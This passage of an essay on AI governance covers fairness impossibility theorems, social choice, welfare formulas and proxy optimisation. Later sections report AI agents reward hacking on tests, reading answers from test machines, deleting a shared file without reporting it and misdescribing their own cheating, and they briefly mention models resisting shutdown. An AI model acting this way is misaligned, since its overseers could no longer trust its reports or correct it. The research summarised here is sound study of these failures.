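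The agency could try to equalise the false positive rates by flagging more innocent people in the second town. To raise the rate there to 20%, it would have to flag 160 of them, and half of all flags in that town would be wrong. It could instead lower the first town's rate to 5%. To do so with the same predictive value, it could flag only 25 innocent people and 100 guilty ones, and would miss 80% of the fraud. A more accurate program might still catch 400 guilty people in the first town while flagging only 25 innocent ones. That would be an improvement, but 94% of flags would then be right in the first town and 80% in the second, so a flag would be stronger evidence of fraud in the first town.

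ProPublica reports that Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward County scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. The scores' predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, but the county made no changes.

### When the conflict disappears

The conflict disappears when base rates are equal. If both towns had 500 fraudulent claimants, the program would wrongly flag 20% of innocent people in each. The conflict also disappears with perfect prediction, because the program flags no innocent people. Neither exception helps much in practice. A government can't choose its base rates when it designs a score, and even with equal base rates, the easiest way to satisfy all three conditions is to give everyone the same score, which is useless.

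Coming close to fairness requires coming close to one of the exceptions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a score nearly meets all three conditions, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show how much unfairness is left over in between. They assume that scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group, and prove that

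$$\text{imbalance} + \text{miscalibration} = \text{MSE}\times\big(P(G{=}1\mid Y{=}1)-P(G{=}1\mid Y{=}0)\big)$$

The left side adds two kinds of unfairness, imbalance and miscalibration, weighted by how many people they affect and how mixed the groups are. Imbalance is the difference in scores between people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the difference in outcomes between people with the same score. On the right, MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions. The term in brackets is the first group's share of the people who have the trait, minus its share of those who don't. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the "total unfairness budget".

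In the fraud example, the first town has 71% of the guilty claimants and 38% of the innocent ones, so the budget is about a third of the mean squared error. Roughly 40% of the budget is the gap in false positives between the towns. The other 60% is easy to miss because it concerns the people the program clears, of whom 20% are guilty in the first town and 5% in the second. Better predictions shrink the budget, but moving unfairness from one of these gaps to the other does not change it.

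Elzayn and Goldin tested this on the COMPAS data with standard software for making predictions fairer. The methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other, and because they also made the predictions less accurate, the total grew. One weakness of the identity is that unfairness in opposite directions cancels out, so the total could be small even when both kinds of unfairness are large.

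They also found that the impossibility result, which concerns yes-or-no outcomes, doesn't always hold for amounts. Suppose an agency predicts how much care people need on a scale from 0 to 100, but knows only whether each person is above or below 50. It predicts 75 for everyone above and 25 for everyone below. One group makes up 90% of the people above 50 and 10% of those below, but within each half of the scale the two groups have the same spread of needs. The groups then differ greatly in average need and the predictions are crude, but each prediction means the same for both groups, and people with equal needs get equal predictions. Real groups would rarely have such closely matched needs within each half, but the example is a reason to be careful about extending the theorem to decisions about amounts.

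### More criteria, more conflicts

Researchers on educational and employment tests had already found in the 1960s and 1970s that their definitions of fairness could not all be met at once, according to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026). Another common definition, statistical parity or independence, requires the system to flag the same share of each group. In the fraud example, that could mean flagging 350 people in each town, but the second town has only 200 guilty claimants, so at least 150 of the people flagged there would be innocent. *The Pokémon Theorem* gives a single proof that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of independence, equal error rates and calibration.

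Their main theorem is broader. A typical fairness criterion compares the average of some quantity in two groups and is met when the averages are equal. They prove that if the groups' data differ at all, then however many such comparisons a system passes, there is another that it fails, even when base rates are equal. So passing a finite checklist can't certify that a system is fair. This conclusion depends on a very demanding standard, which counts every difference between the groups' data as a possible unfairness, even differences that nobody would complain about. Their finding that the worst remaining disparity shrinks as well-chosen criteria are added may be more useful to a regulator.

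Removing information about group membership doesn't solve the problem either. COMPAS doesn't use race, but it uses factors that vary with race, such as prior arrests. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ between groups, data that contains no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, can't predict the outcome at all.

Even two measures of the same gap can move in opposite directions. A city that houses people in order of need might have 200 people from group A and 200 from group B on its list, with 90 from A and 10 from B in the neediest tier. With 250 homes, the city houses the whole top tier and half of everyone else, or 72.5% of A and 52.5% of B. With only 10 homes, it holds a lottery in the top tier and can expect to house 4.5% of A and 0.5% of B. The gap between the two rates falls from 20 percentage points to 4, but the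 ratio of A's rate to B's rises from 1.4 to 9. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) proves that when an agency ranks people strictly in this way, the relative gap can grow without limit as resources shrink. A minister and a critic could therefore both quote accurate figures and disagree about whether the same policy had become fairer.

### The complaint that the question is too narrow

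In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argues that the impossibility comes from looking at decisions in isolation. A formal criterion takes the choice between jail and release as given and specifies only how a score should sort people into them. He proposes judging instead whether using the algorithm promotes justice in practice, which requires considering the inequalities that produced the base rates and the policies attached to the score.

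How much harm unequal error rates do depends on how courts use the scores. Chouldechova analyses a simple rule under which people flagged as high risk get a longer sentence. If the flag adds one year, ProPublica's figures imply that among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants. If the flag brought an offer of help instead of a penalty, the same gap in errors would do much less damage. Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend scores that indicate the same risk regardless of race, because they think giving equally risky people different scores would violate equal treatment. But they also say that courts should look for other policies, such as replacing money bail with electronic monitoring so that nobody goes to jail unnecessarily.

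The base rates may be wrong. COMPAS predicts arrests, and the police may arrest Black people more often than white people who commit the same offence. Some of the "true cases" in the data would then result from unequal policing, and a score could satisfy every criterion and still repeat that bias.

I think the critics are right that a fairness metric can't settle whether a government should jail people before trial. But their argument only partly avoids the conflict between fairness criteria. A better policy can make errors less harmful, and a fairer society might have more equal base rates. The criteria still conflict as long as a government has to pick out some people on uncertain evidence and base rates differ between groups.

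### Real trade-offs and badly designed rules

A government could misuse these theorems to excuse any disparity as unavoidable. Testing that excuse means asking whether a different rule could have done better with the same information. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, study this question with a *fairness-accuracy frontier*. They measure accuracy by the error rate in each of two groups, and fairness by how close those rates are. One rule beats another if it has lower error rates for both groups and a smaller gap between them. The frontier is the set of results that no available rule can beat.

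One example is a hospital whose algorithm misdiagnoses 10% of Red patients and 50% of Blue patients. Suppose another rule, using the same records, would misdiagnose 9% and 30%. The first rule is then off the frontier, because the second makes fewer errors for both groups, and the designer of the first can't defend it as a trade-off. But if every rule that lowered the Blue rate to 30% raised the Red rate to 20%, the hospital would have to choose between fewer errors for Red patients and fewer for Blue patients.

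It might even consider making diagnoses worse for everyone to narrow the gap. Suppose Blue patients fare worse than Red patients even under the rule that is best for Blue patients, whatever it does to Red ones, perhaps because Blue patients' medical records are poorer. The data are then *group-skewed*, and narrowing the gap further than that rule does would raise both groups' errors. In the version published in 2026, Liang and colleagues prove that reducing accuracy for both groups to increase fairness is justified if and only if the data are group-skewed. "Justified" here means that somebody who cares enough about equality could prefer it. They don't argue that anyone should, and many people would object to harming Red patients when no Blue patient gains.

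They also consider a regulator who controls what data an algorithm may use, while somebody else, who cares only about accuracy, designs it. If the data aren't skewed, banning information about group membership leaves the regulator worse off, however much weight he puts on fairness. Excluding test scores from university admissions also leaves him worse off, whatever that weight, if the university may consider applicants' group identity. But if the law forbids this, as it now does in the United States, excluding test scores may be the best choice for some regulators.

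Applying this to a real system requires estimating the frontier from data. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024), by Liu and Molinari, gives statistical methods for estimating it and for testing whether a particular algorithm lies on it. A harder problem is that outcomes are often missing. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans.

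In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) deal with missing outcomes by considering every way they could have turned out. In one version, they measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how equally the groups receive each decision. If no possible set of missing outcomes would put the existing rule on the frontier, the rule is badly designed, and they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. American courts already ask a similar question, since an employer's selection method can be unlawful if another would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect. The October 2026 draft doesn't apply the method to a real case. A rule could also pass the test only because too many outcomes are missing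 to rule it out.

### Arrow's theorem on combining rankings

Besides making predictions about people, a governor might need to combine what they want, and there are proofs that reasonable requirements for doing this also conflict. The best known is by the economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951).

Suppose three residents each rank a clinic, a park and a road from best to worst. Ana ranks them clinic, park, road. Ben ranks them park, road, clinic, and Cara ranks them road, clinic, park. By two votes to one, the clinic beats the park, the park beats the road, and the road beats the clinic, so majority voting gives no ranking of the three.

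Arrow asked whether any other procedure would do better. He required the procedure to turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should agree (*unanimity*). The group's order of two options should depend only on how people order those two (*independence*). No single person's preferences should always decide the group ranking (*no dictator*). He proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets all these requirements.

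Awarding points shows how a sensible method can fail. Suppose each voter's first choice gets two points and the second choice gets one. Three voters rank the options clinic, park, road, and two rank them park, road, clinic. The park beats the clinic by seven points to six. If those two voters now move the road to last place, the clinic wins by eight to seven, although nobody has changed their mind about the clinic and the park. An AI system that knew every voter's ranking would face the same problem. It could ignore the voters and impose its own ranking, but it would then violate unanimity whenever they all disagreed with it.

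The main way around Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings contain. If we could measure how much each option would benefit each resident, and compare benefits between people, we could rank the options by total benefit. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of social welfare function, but somebody has to decide how to compare Ana's gain with Ben's loss, and their rankings don't contain enough information to settle it. We can also avoid the problem when people's preferences have a simple structure. If everyone has a favourite tax rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it, majority voting produces no cycles and the median voter's favourite wins.

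### Sen's conflict between rights and unanimity

The economist Amartya Sen found a conflict that can arise with only two people. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he imagines a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* that could be read by a prudish man, by a lewd man, or by nobody. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread.

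If each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book, then nobody reading it should rank above the prude reading it, since the prude chooses not to. The lewd man reading it should rank above nobody reading it, since he chooses to. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so that option should rank higher. These three rankings form a cycle, so every option has another above it. Sen proved that no procedure that works for all possible preferences can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people a private choice each.

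A governor that aims to give people what they want by always following unanimous preferences could never choose to have the lewd man read the book, even though he would read it if each man made his own choice. The usual response is to deny that every preference should count. The prude's strongest wish concerns what somebody else reads, and a governor could disregard such wishes when they conflict with a right. Some philosophers prefer to let people trade their rights, so that the prude could agree to read the book if the lewd man promised not to. Disregarding wishes requires a list of private matters, and trading rights requires a way to enforce the promise without intruding on what people read.

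### Why better reasoning isn't enough

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows the exact probability that someone with a given set of recorded facts has the trait, so their theorem applies even to a system that has learned everything it can from the data. An AI system that reasoned better than any person would face the same limit unless it could get new facts that distinguished people who have the trait from those who don't.

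Better reasoning can still find a rule that is better for everybody than the current one. It can also show that lowering the first town's false positive rate to 5%, with the same predictive value, means letting 300 more fraudulent claims through. But it can't deduce from those numbers whether sparing 75 innocent people an investigation is worth that. Somebody has to say how much each outcome matters before a machine can calculate the best rule.

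## The problem of stating what a governor should maximise

A governor that works out its own decisions needs an objective, and people disagree about what that objective should be. Even people who agree may be unable to write down what they want in a form a machine can compute, and the machine will then maximise something that only resembles it.

### Three policies and three formulas

Suppose a government has to choose between three policies, which would leave three residents with these incomes, in thousands of pounds a year:

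| Policy | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 120 | 180 | 10 | 60,000 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 80 | 160 | 30 | 120,000 |
| C | 25 | 60 | 90 | 175 | 25 | 135,000 |

A has the largest sum, B the highest minimum and C the largest product. The sum, minimum and product are all social welfare functions, formulas that turn everyone's well-being (here, their income) into one number so that a government can rank policies.

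Ranking by the sum counts a pound the same whoever receives it. Ranking by the minimum, an approach associated with the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the poorest resident's income. It ranks B above C, although B takes 10 from each of the other two residents to give the poorest 5. Ranking by the product treats equal percentage gains alike, so doubling the poorest resident's income counts as much as doubling the richest's.

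The three formulas use the same facts, so no further calculation from those facts can show which one is right. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, restate a standard point from welfare economics, that adopting any particular formula requires "value judgments". Economists often express the choice as a single number, ε, which sets how much priority the poor receive:

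$$W = \sum_i \frac{x_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With ε at 0, this is the sum of the incomes *x*. As ε approaches 1, it ranks policies by the product of the incomes, and as ε grows without limit, it ranks them by the lowest income. In the example, A is best if ε is below about 0.13, C if it is between 0.13 and about 1.6, and B if it is higher. The Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising policies, has used 1.3, which would make C the best policy.

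Part of this choice is factual. An extra £1,000 probably does more for a poor person's well-being than for a rich person's, and researchers can try to estimate how much more. But even if they measured everyone's well-being perfectly, including the comparisons between people that Arrow's theorem leaves out, the government would still have to decide whether to maximise total well-being or give priority to those who have least of it.

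When an objective combines several goals, its weights involve similar judgements. Kumar and colleagues score a simulated society of six AI agents by adding 0.5 times its productivity to 0.3 times the share of agents who survive, and subtracting 0.2 times the amount of conflict. Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. With these weights, a rise of 40 percentage points in productivity offsets going from no conflict to the maximum, and the loss of one agent in six lowers the score as much as a 10-point fall in productivity. Those trade-offs might be reasonable for a simulation, but anyone proposing such a formula for people should state them, because few voters would notice them in the weights.

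### When a measure becomes a target

A government that had settled on a formula would still need numbers to put into it. Well-being is hard to measure, so governments use proxies, such as income. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives the example of a university department that judges its research by counting publications. At first, trying to publish more improves the research. Later, the department publishes many variations on the same paper, and its count keeps rising while its research gets worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

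In the early 2000s the government set maximum waiting times for English hospitals and punished managers who missed them. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how one hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and that was probably an undercount. Other hospitals falsified their figures. The National Audit Office found that nine NHS trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

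Auditors can catch falsified records, but the harm at the eye hospital came from what the target left out, so an audit of its waiting times could have found every figure correct.

The targets also did some good. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which didn't put the same pressure on its managers, and concluded in 2008 that the English regime had shortened waits. So Goodhart's law doesn't mean that proxies always fail.

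### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when pursuing an incomplete objective makes people worse off. In their model, the state of the world is a list of goods that people care about, and more of any good is always better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one good means less of another. Each good also has a lowest possible level. People can't describe everything they care about, so they give the machine a proxy that covers only some of the goods. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

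If the process settles down, every good that the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted good were above that level, the machine could give up a little of it, spend the freed resources on a good that the proxy includes, and raise its score, so the process would not yet have settled down. The machine needs no hostility towards the omitted goods to do this, only a use for the resources they take up.

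Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its owners care about four goods: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the proxy is the sum of those two.

Suppose the website starts with 5 of each good, which uses all its resources and gives the highest true value it can reach. Maximising the proxy moves it from (5, 5, 5, 5) to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0). The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, so a manager who saw only the proxy would report a 41% improvement, even though true value falls from 20 to 14.1.

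The loss stops there because no good can fall below zero. The main theorem covers goods that can fall much further, with negative amounts standing for harms. It requires *compactness*, which means that for any level of true value, however low, the affordable states of the world that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually either run out of resources or fall below that level. Diminishing returns tend to make this true, since each further gain in one good then makes up for a smaller loss of the others.

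Under this condition, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that for any incomplete proxy and any level of true value, fully optimising the proxy will push true value down to that level or lower, provided that an omitted good can fall far enough. To prove this, they take all the states that are at least as good as the chosen level and pick the one with the highest proxy score. From that state, the machine can still raise its score by sacrificing more of an omitted good, so the states with the highest proxy scores must fall below the chosen level.

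Neth has a two-good example that makes the theorem easier to picture. The goods are *x* and *y*, true value is their sum, the proxy is *x* alone, and resources require that

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

If *y* can't go below 0, the machine pushes it to 0 and gets *x* up to 4.25. If *y* can fall to −10, the machine pushes it there and gets *x* up to 4.32, which gains 0.07 on the proxy and reduces true value by almost 10. If *y* can fall to −100, the machine pushes it there too. The further gain is too small to see at two decimal places, and true value falls to about −96. Nothing in the objective gives the machine a reason to stop, although a sensible person would have stopped long before this.

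### Neth's criticism of the theorem

Neth accepts the mathematics but argues that compactness doesn't capture when proxies fail, partly because the theorem shows only what would happen if some omitted good could fall far enough. In the two-good example with both goods bounded at 0, suppose the world starts at (2, 2), with a true value of 4. Maximising the proxy raises the true value to about 4.25, so people end up slightly better off even though compactness holds and the proxy is incomplete.

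The condition is also too strict, because it excludes any measure of value that has a floor. If the threshold for "good enough" is set below that floor, every feasible state meets it, and the set of such states is unbounded. But a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds if some omitted good is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that good at its minimum is worse than today's. When the condition holds, full optimisation leaves people worse off than they started, because it drives omitted goods to their minimum. The website at (5, 5, 5, 5) meets this condition. With no diversity of content, the most value it could get from the other three goods is 17.3, less than the 20 it has now.

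A badly run website that began at (3, 3, 3, 3), with a total of 12, would not meet the condition. Maximising the same proxy would raise its total to 14.1. So a crude objective can help where things are going badly and resources are unused, and it does most damage where people already have a reasonable balance of the things they value. A government that extends a system from a failing service to one that works may therefore do harm, even if the system improved the first service.

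Neth also measures the loss from using a proxy. The *ideal* loss is the gap between the best possible outcome and the one the proxy leads to, which is 5.9 for the website. The *actual* loss is measured from the starting point, so it is also 5.9 for the website that starts at (5, 5, 5, 5), but −2.1 for the badly run one, which gains from the proxy. Even for the badly run website, finding out the true objective would be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 5.9 in value.

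Both analyses are about the long run. Neither gives the speed at which a machine gets there, which could be days or decades.

### An objective that is almost right

In the website example, two of the four goods are missing, and a careful designer might hope to do much better. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026, version of 24 August) studies machines whose values have passed a demanding test. In its simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and the test limits the share of them to which the machine and the people assign different values.

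One example of the problem is a railway junction where an AI system controls two switches as two trains approach. People would like both trains to go straight on. A turn slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

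The system agrees with people about three settings out of four, but it will always choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a proxy this disastrous can pass any test that allows even one disagreement. A junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings, so a system could agree with people about 99.9% of them and still pick the worst one.

In a second model, the world varies continuously, and a proxy can pass the test even if it differs slightly from people's values everywhere and greatly in a small share of cases. Some disastrous proxy will pass however strict the test is, unless the test requires perfect agreement. The proof constructs such a proxy by taking people's own values and adding a very narrow spike in value at the worst possible state.

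A third model addresses Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave goods out. In this model, the machine's objective includes everything people care about but trades the goods off at different rates. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant whose AI manager values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but may still spend the whole budget on serving as many bad meals as possible. The machine won't leave resources idle, because using them would always improve its score. But people may hate the balance it chooses, even though its list of goods is complete.

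*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an objective that gives even a slight reward for a step towards the goal can make staying at that step the highest-scoring policy. For example, if an employment agency's software earned a little credit for each week a claimant spent in training, it could, under some conditions, keep people in training and never find them jobs.

### Possible disasters and likely ones

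These proofs show that a disastrous proxy exists among all the proxies that would pass the test, not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say this explicitly. They call the proxy with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect that, with a strong test, the most natural proxies would suit people well.

A rough calculation shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose the system has one mistaken value for the ten-switch junction, a random number between 0 and 1 assigned to a random setting. If the best setting is worth 0.9, the chance that the mistake makes the worst setting look best is about one in 10,000.

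Real mistakes aren't random in this way, and they could be more dangerous. A system learns least about situations that are rare in its training, such as disasters. A maximiser also searches for whatever its objective overrates, so it will find mistakes that ordinary use would never reveal. On the other hand, people who test railways check the crash first rather than sampling settings at random. Cross and colleagues note that if a test always includes the unique worst state, no proxy that passes can lead to that state, though proxies that lead to something nearly as bad can still pass.

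Estimating the real probability would require knowing which objectives training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest that training may favour simple ones, but note that "simple" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a language for describing the objectives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to arguments that AI will disempower humanity. Developers may well release many systems whose goals are undesirable in some way, but those arguments depend on misalignment in a much stronger sense.

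### How often AI systems cheat on their tasks

There is better evidence on the more modest question of whether today's AI systems exploit the gap between a stated task and its purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The two highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

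One scenario resembles the eye hospital case. The agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Free space went up, but the task's wording had left out the other team's needs.

The differences between models suggest that developers have some control over this behaviour. But the exact ranking is uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was 4.1%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

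Cheating can make a score misleading even when nobody intends it to. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a check of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so choosing a system by its pass rate would have meant choosing partly for its ability to cheat. Some models had searched the internet for published answers, and others had read the answers from the computers running the test.

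Asking AI systems whether they cheated isn't a reliable check. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or breaks the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, though AISI hadn't prompted them to. When the testers asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

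A government would probably run many agents that can see one another's work, and cheating can spread among them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat.

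These experiments involve programming and security tasks, so their percentages can't be read as forecasts of how often an AI system would cheat at running a benefits office. They do establish that training produces systems that exploit badly specified tasks, so the problem is more than a mathematical possibility, but they don't show systems pursuing the extreme outcomes in the theorems. Even if cheating were rare, the original problem would remain, because an agent could follow the spirit of its instructions perfectly and the people who wrote them could still have forgotten something important.

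### Revising the objective

Rationality alone would not prevent these problems, because a governor with perfectly consistent preferences could still pursue the wrong thing. Decision theorists have shown that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if maximising some quantity, but Neth points out that the conditions don't restrict what that quantity is.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy as the world changes. At each stage, people include in the objective the goods for which a given amount of resources would currently add the most value. In the website example, these are whichever goods are scarcest. Suppose the website starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with a true value of 18. Pursuing revenue and engagement takes it to (5, 5, 5, 5), with a value of 20. The owners keep this gain if they stop or change the objective at that point. Otherwise, the website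 goes on to (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0).

This method provably improves matters at every stage, but only if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with how often people check on it. Without the assumption about waste, there is no guarantee. In the worst case, the machine destroys a great deal of a good left out of its objective for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The need to move slowly is also a problem for governments, since the effects of a change to schools or pensions can take many years to appear.

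Neth objects that people would have to be able to measure all the goods to know which matter most at each stage, and if they could do that they would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a less ambitious version he calls "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best proxy they can think of, watch whether life is getting better or worse overall, and stop when it gets worse. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even any improvement, but people need only a general sense of whether life is improving.

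He thinks it is a plausible approach to public policy, but notes that laws and institutions may keep a failing policy going. The approach also requires a machine that people can switch off. There is some evidence of language models resisting shutdown, although it's unclear how much of that is role-play.

Both versions need information from outside the objective. At the eye hospital, staff provided it by reporting patients who had come to harm. People can also provide it by complaining, appealing or voting, and some researchers have trained systems on people's votes. A governor working by reasoning alone has none of these sources, and would see its score rising, as the website's manager did.

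### Pursuing the objective less hard

If the harm comes from optimising a proxy too far, a governor could optimise it less. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that optimisation must be limited because nobody can tell in advance at what point a proxy will start to fail. That is a good reason for caution, but it also makes it hard to know where to set the limit. In the website example, stopping halfway would be too late from one starting point and too early from another.

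Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, a design that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the highest-scoring options, such as the top tenth, instead of always taking the top one. At the ten-switch junction, a maximiser with the bad objective causes a crash every time. A quantilizer picks from about 102 settings, one of which causes a crash, so its risk is about 1%. That is much safer but still useless for a railway, because a junction that changed its switches 100 times a day could expect a crash daily.

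The quantilizer works better if it draws on a safer set of options, such as the settings that human signallers have used, weighted by how often they used them, instead of treating all 1,024 settings alike. Taking the top tenth then makes no setting more than ten times as likely as it was under the signallers. If the signallers caused this crash once in ten million operations, the quantilizer would cause it at most once in a million.

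A government could apply the same idea by letting a system choose only among the kinds of decision that its officials already make. The system's decisions would be roughly as good as those its better officials make on a good day, which may be well worth having. But the government would give up the unfamiliar policies that were supposed to be the advantage of a superhuman governor, because past practice offers no protection for those.

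### Fixed constraints and rights

Designers can also place some outcomes out of bounds whatever the score, as the filter in the Nashville traffic system does.

In the four-good example, suppose the law requires at least 4 of each omitted good. The machine then ends at about (5.8, 5.8, 4, 4), with a true value of 19.7. The loss is 0.3 instead of 5.9, so a rough constraint can achieve most of what a perfect objective would. But it protects only the goods it lists. If the law sets a minimum for community well-being but not for diversity, the machine ends at (6.5, 6.5, 0, 4), with a value of 17. In both cases the machine provides only the legal minimum of each protected good, so lawmakers should expect to get exactly the amount they require.

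Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stronger rule, which forbids the machine to change any omitted good. Starting from (3, 3, 6, 6), the website's total could then rise only from 18 to 19.5, but the machine could never make things worse. They acknowledge that it is difficult to keep a machine from affecting a large and unknown set of things. For a government it may be impossible, because a change in taxes or housing affects almost everything.

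How a constraint is enforced also matters. Kouremetis tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed the prohibited methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, which reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight of the 22 models still passed puzzles by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the instructions. The models also searched the web less and probed the test's computers more. A written prohibition can therefore shift bad behaviour to places that its writers didn't monitor. A filter that makes the action impossible is safer where engineers can build one.

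Rights are the most familiar constraints on governments. They stop a governor from sacrificing one person whenever that would raise the total, as the sum in the three-policy example would allow. Applying them still takes judgement, because rights can conflict with each other and, as Sen's book example showed, with what everybody prefers. Most rights also have to allow for risk. An absolute right never to face a mistaken fraud investigation would end all fraud investigations, since any of them might be mistaken. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk to an innocent person is acceptable.

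A right of appeal has an advantage over a list of protected goods because it doesn't require legislators to foresee what the governor will damage. A patient waiting for a follow-up appointment can object to the delay even though nobody thought to set a target for it, and her objection gives the hospital a reason to change its targets.

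## Whether reasoning can supply missing facts and values

An AI system that governs without hearing complaints or holding votes has to make up for their absence by reasoning. Machine reasoning has improved so quickly that arguments about its weakness go out of date within months, so this section starts with what it can do now.

### What AI systems can now prove

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's language model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, instead of an ordinary paper. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Working with academic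 communities to build scientific understanding* announced results on the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard some problems are to compute.

Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out for humans, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians accepted it anyway. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after one day, once dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This is rather like Sætra's magical decision box, since people rely on an answer whose reasoning they haven't followed. They can rely on the proof because checking it is mechanical, however hard it was to find.

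Proof checkers can't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to type this into the proof checker Lean produces a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The false statement compiles without an error, although nobody could prove it. Buzzard also notes that OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its recent theorems, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result.

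Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has written a statement of the goal "govern this country well" that experts would accept, and no program could check a policy against that goal.

### A theorem about accuracy, trust and reasoning

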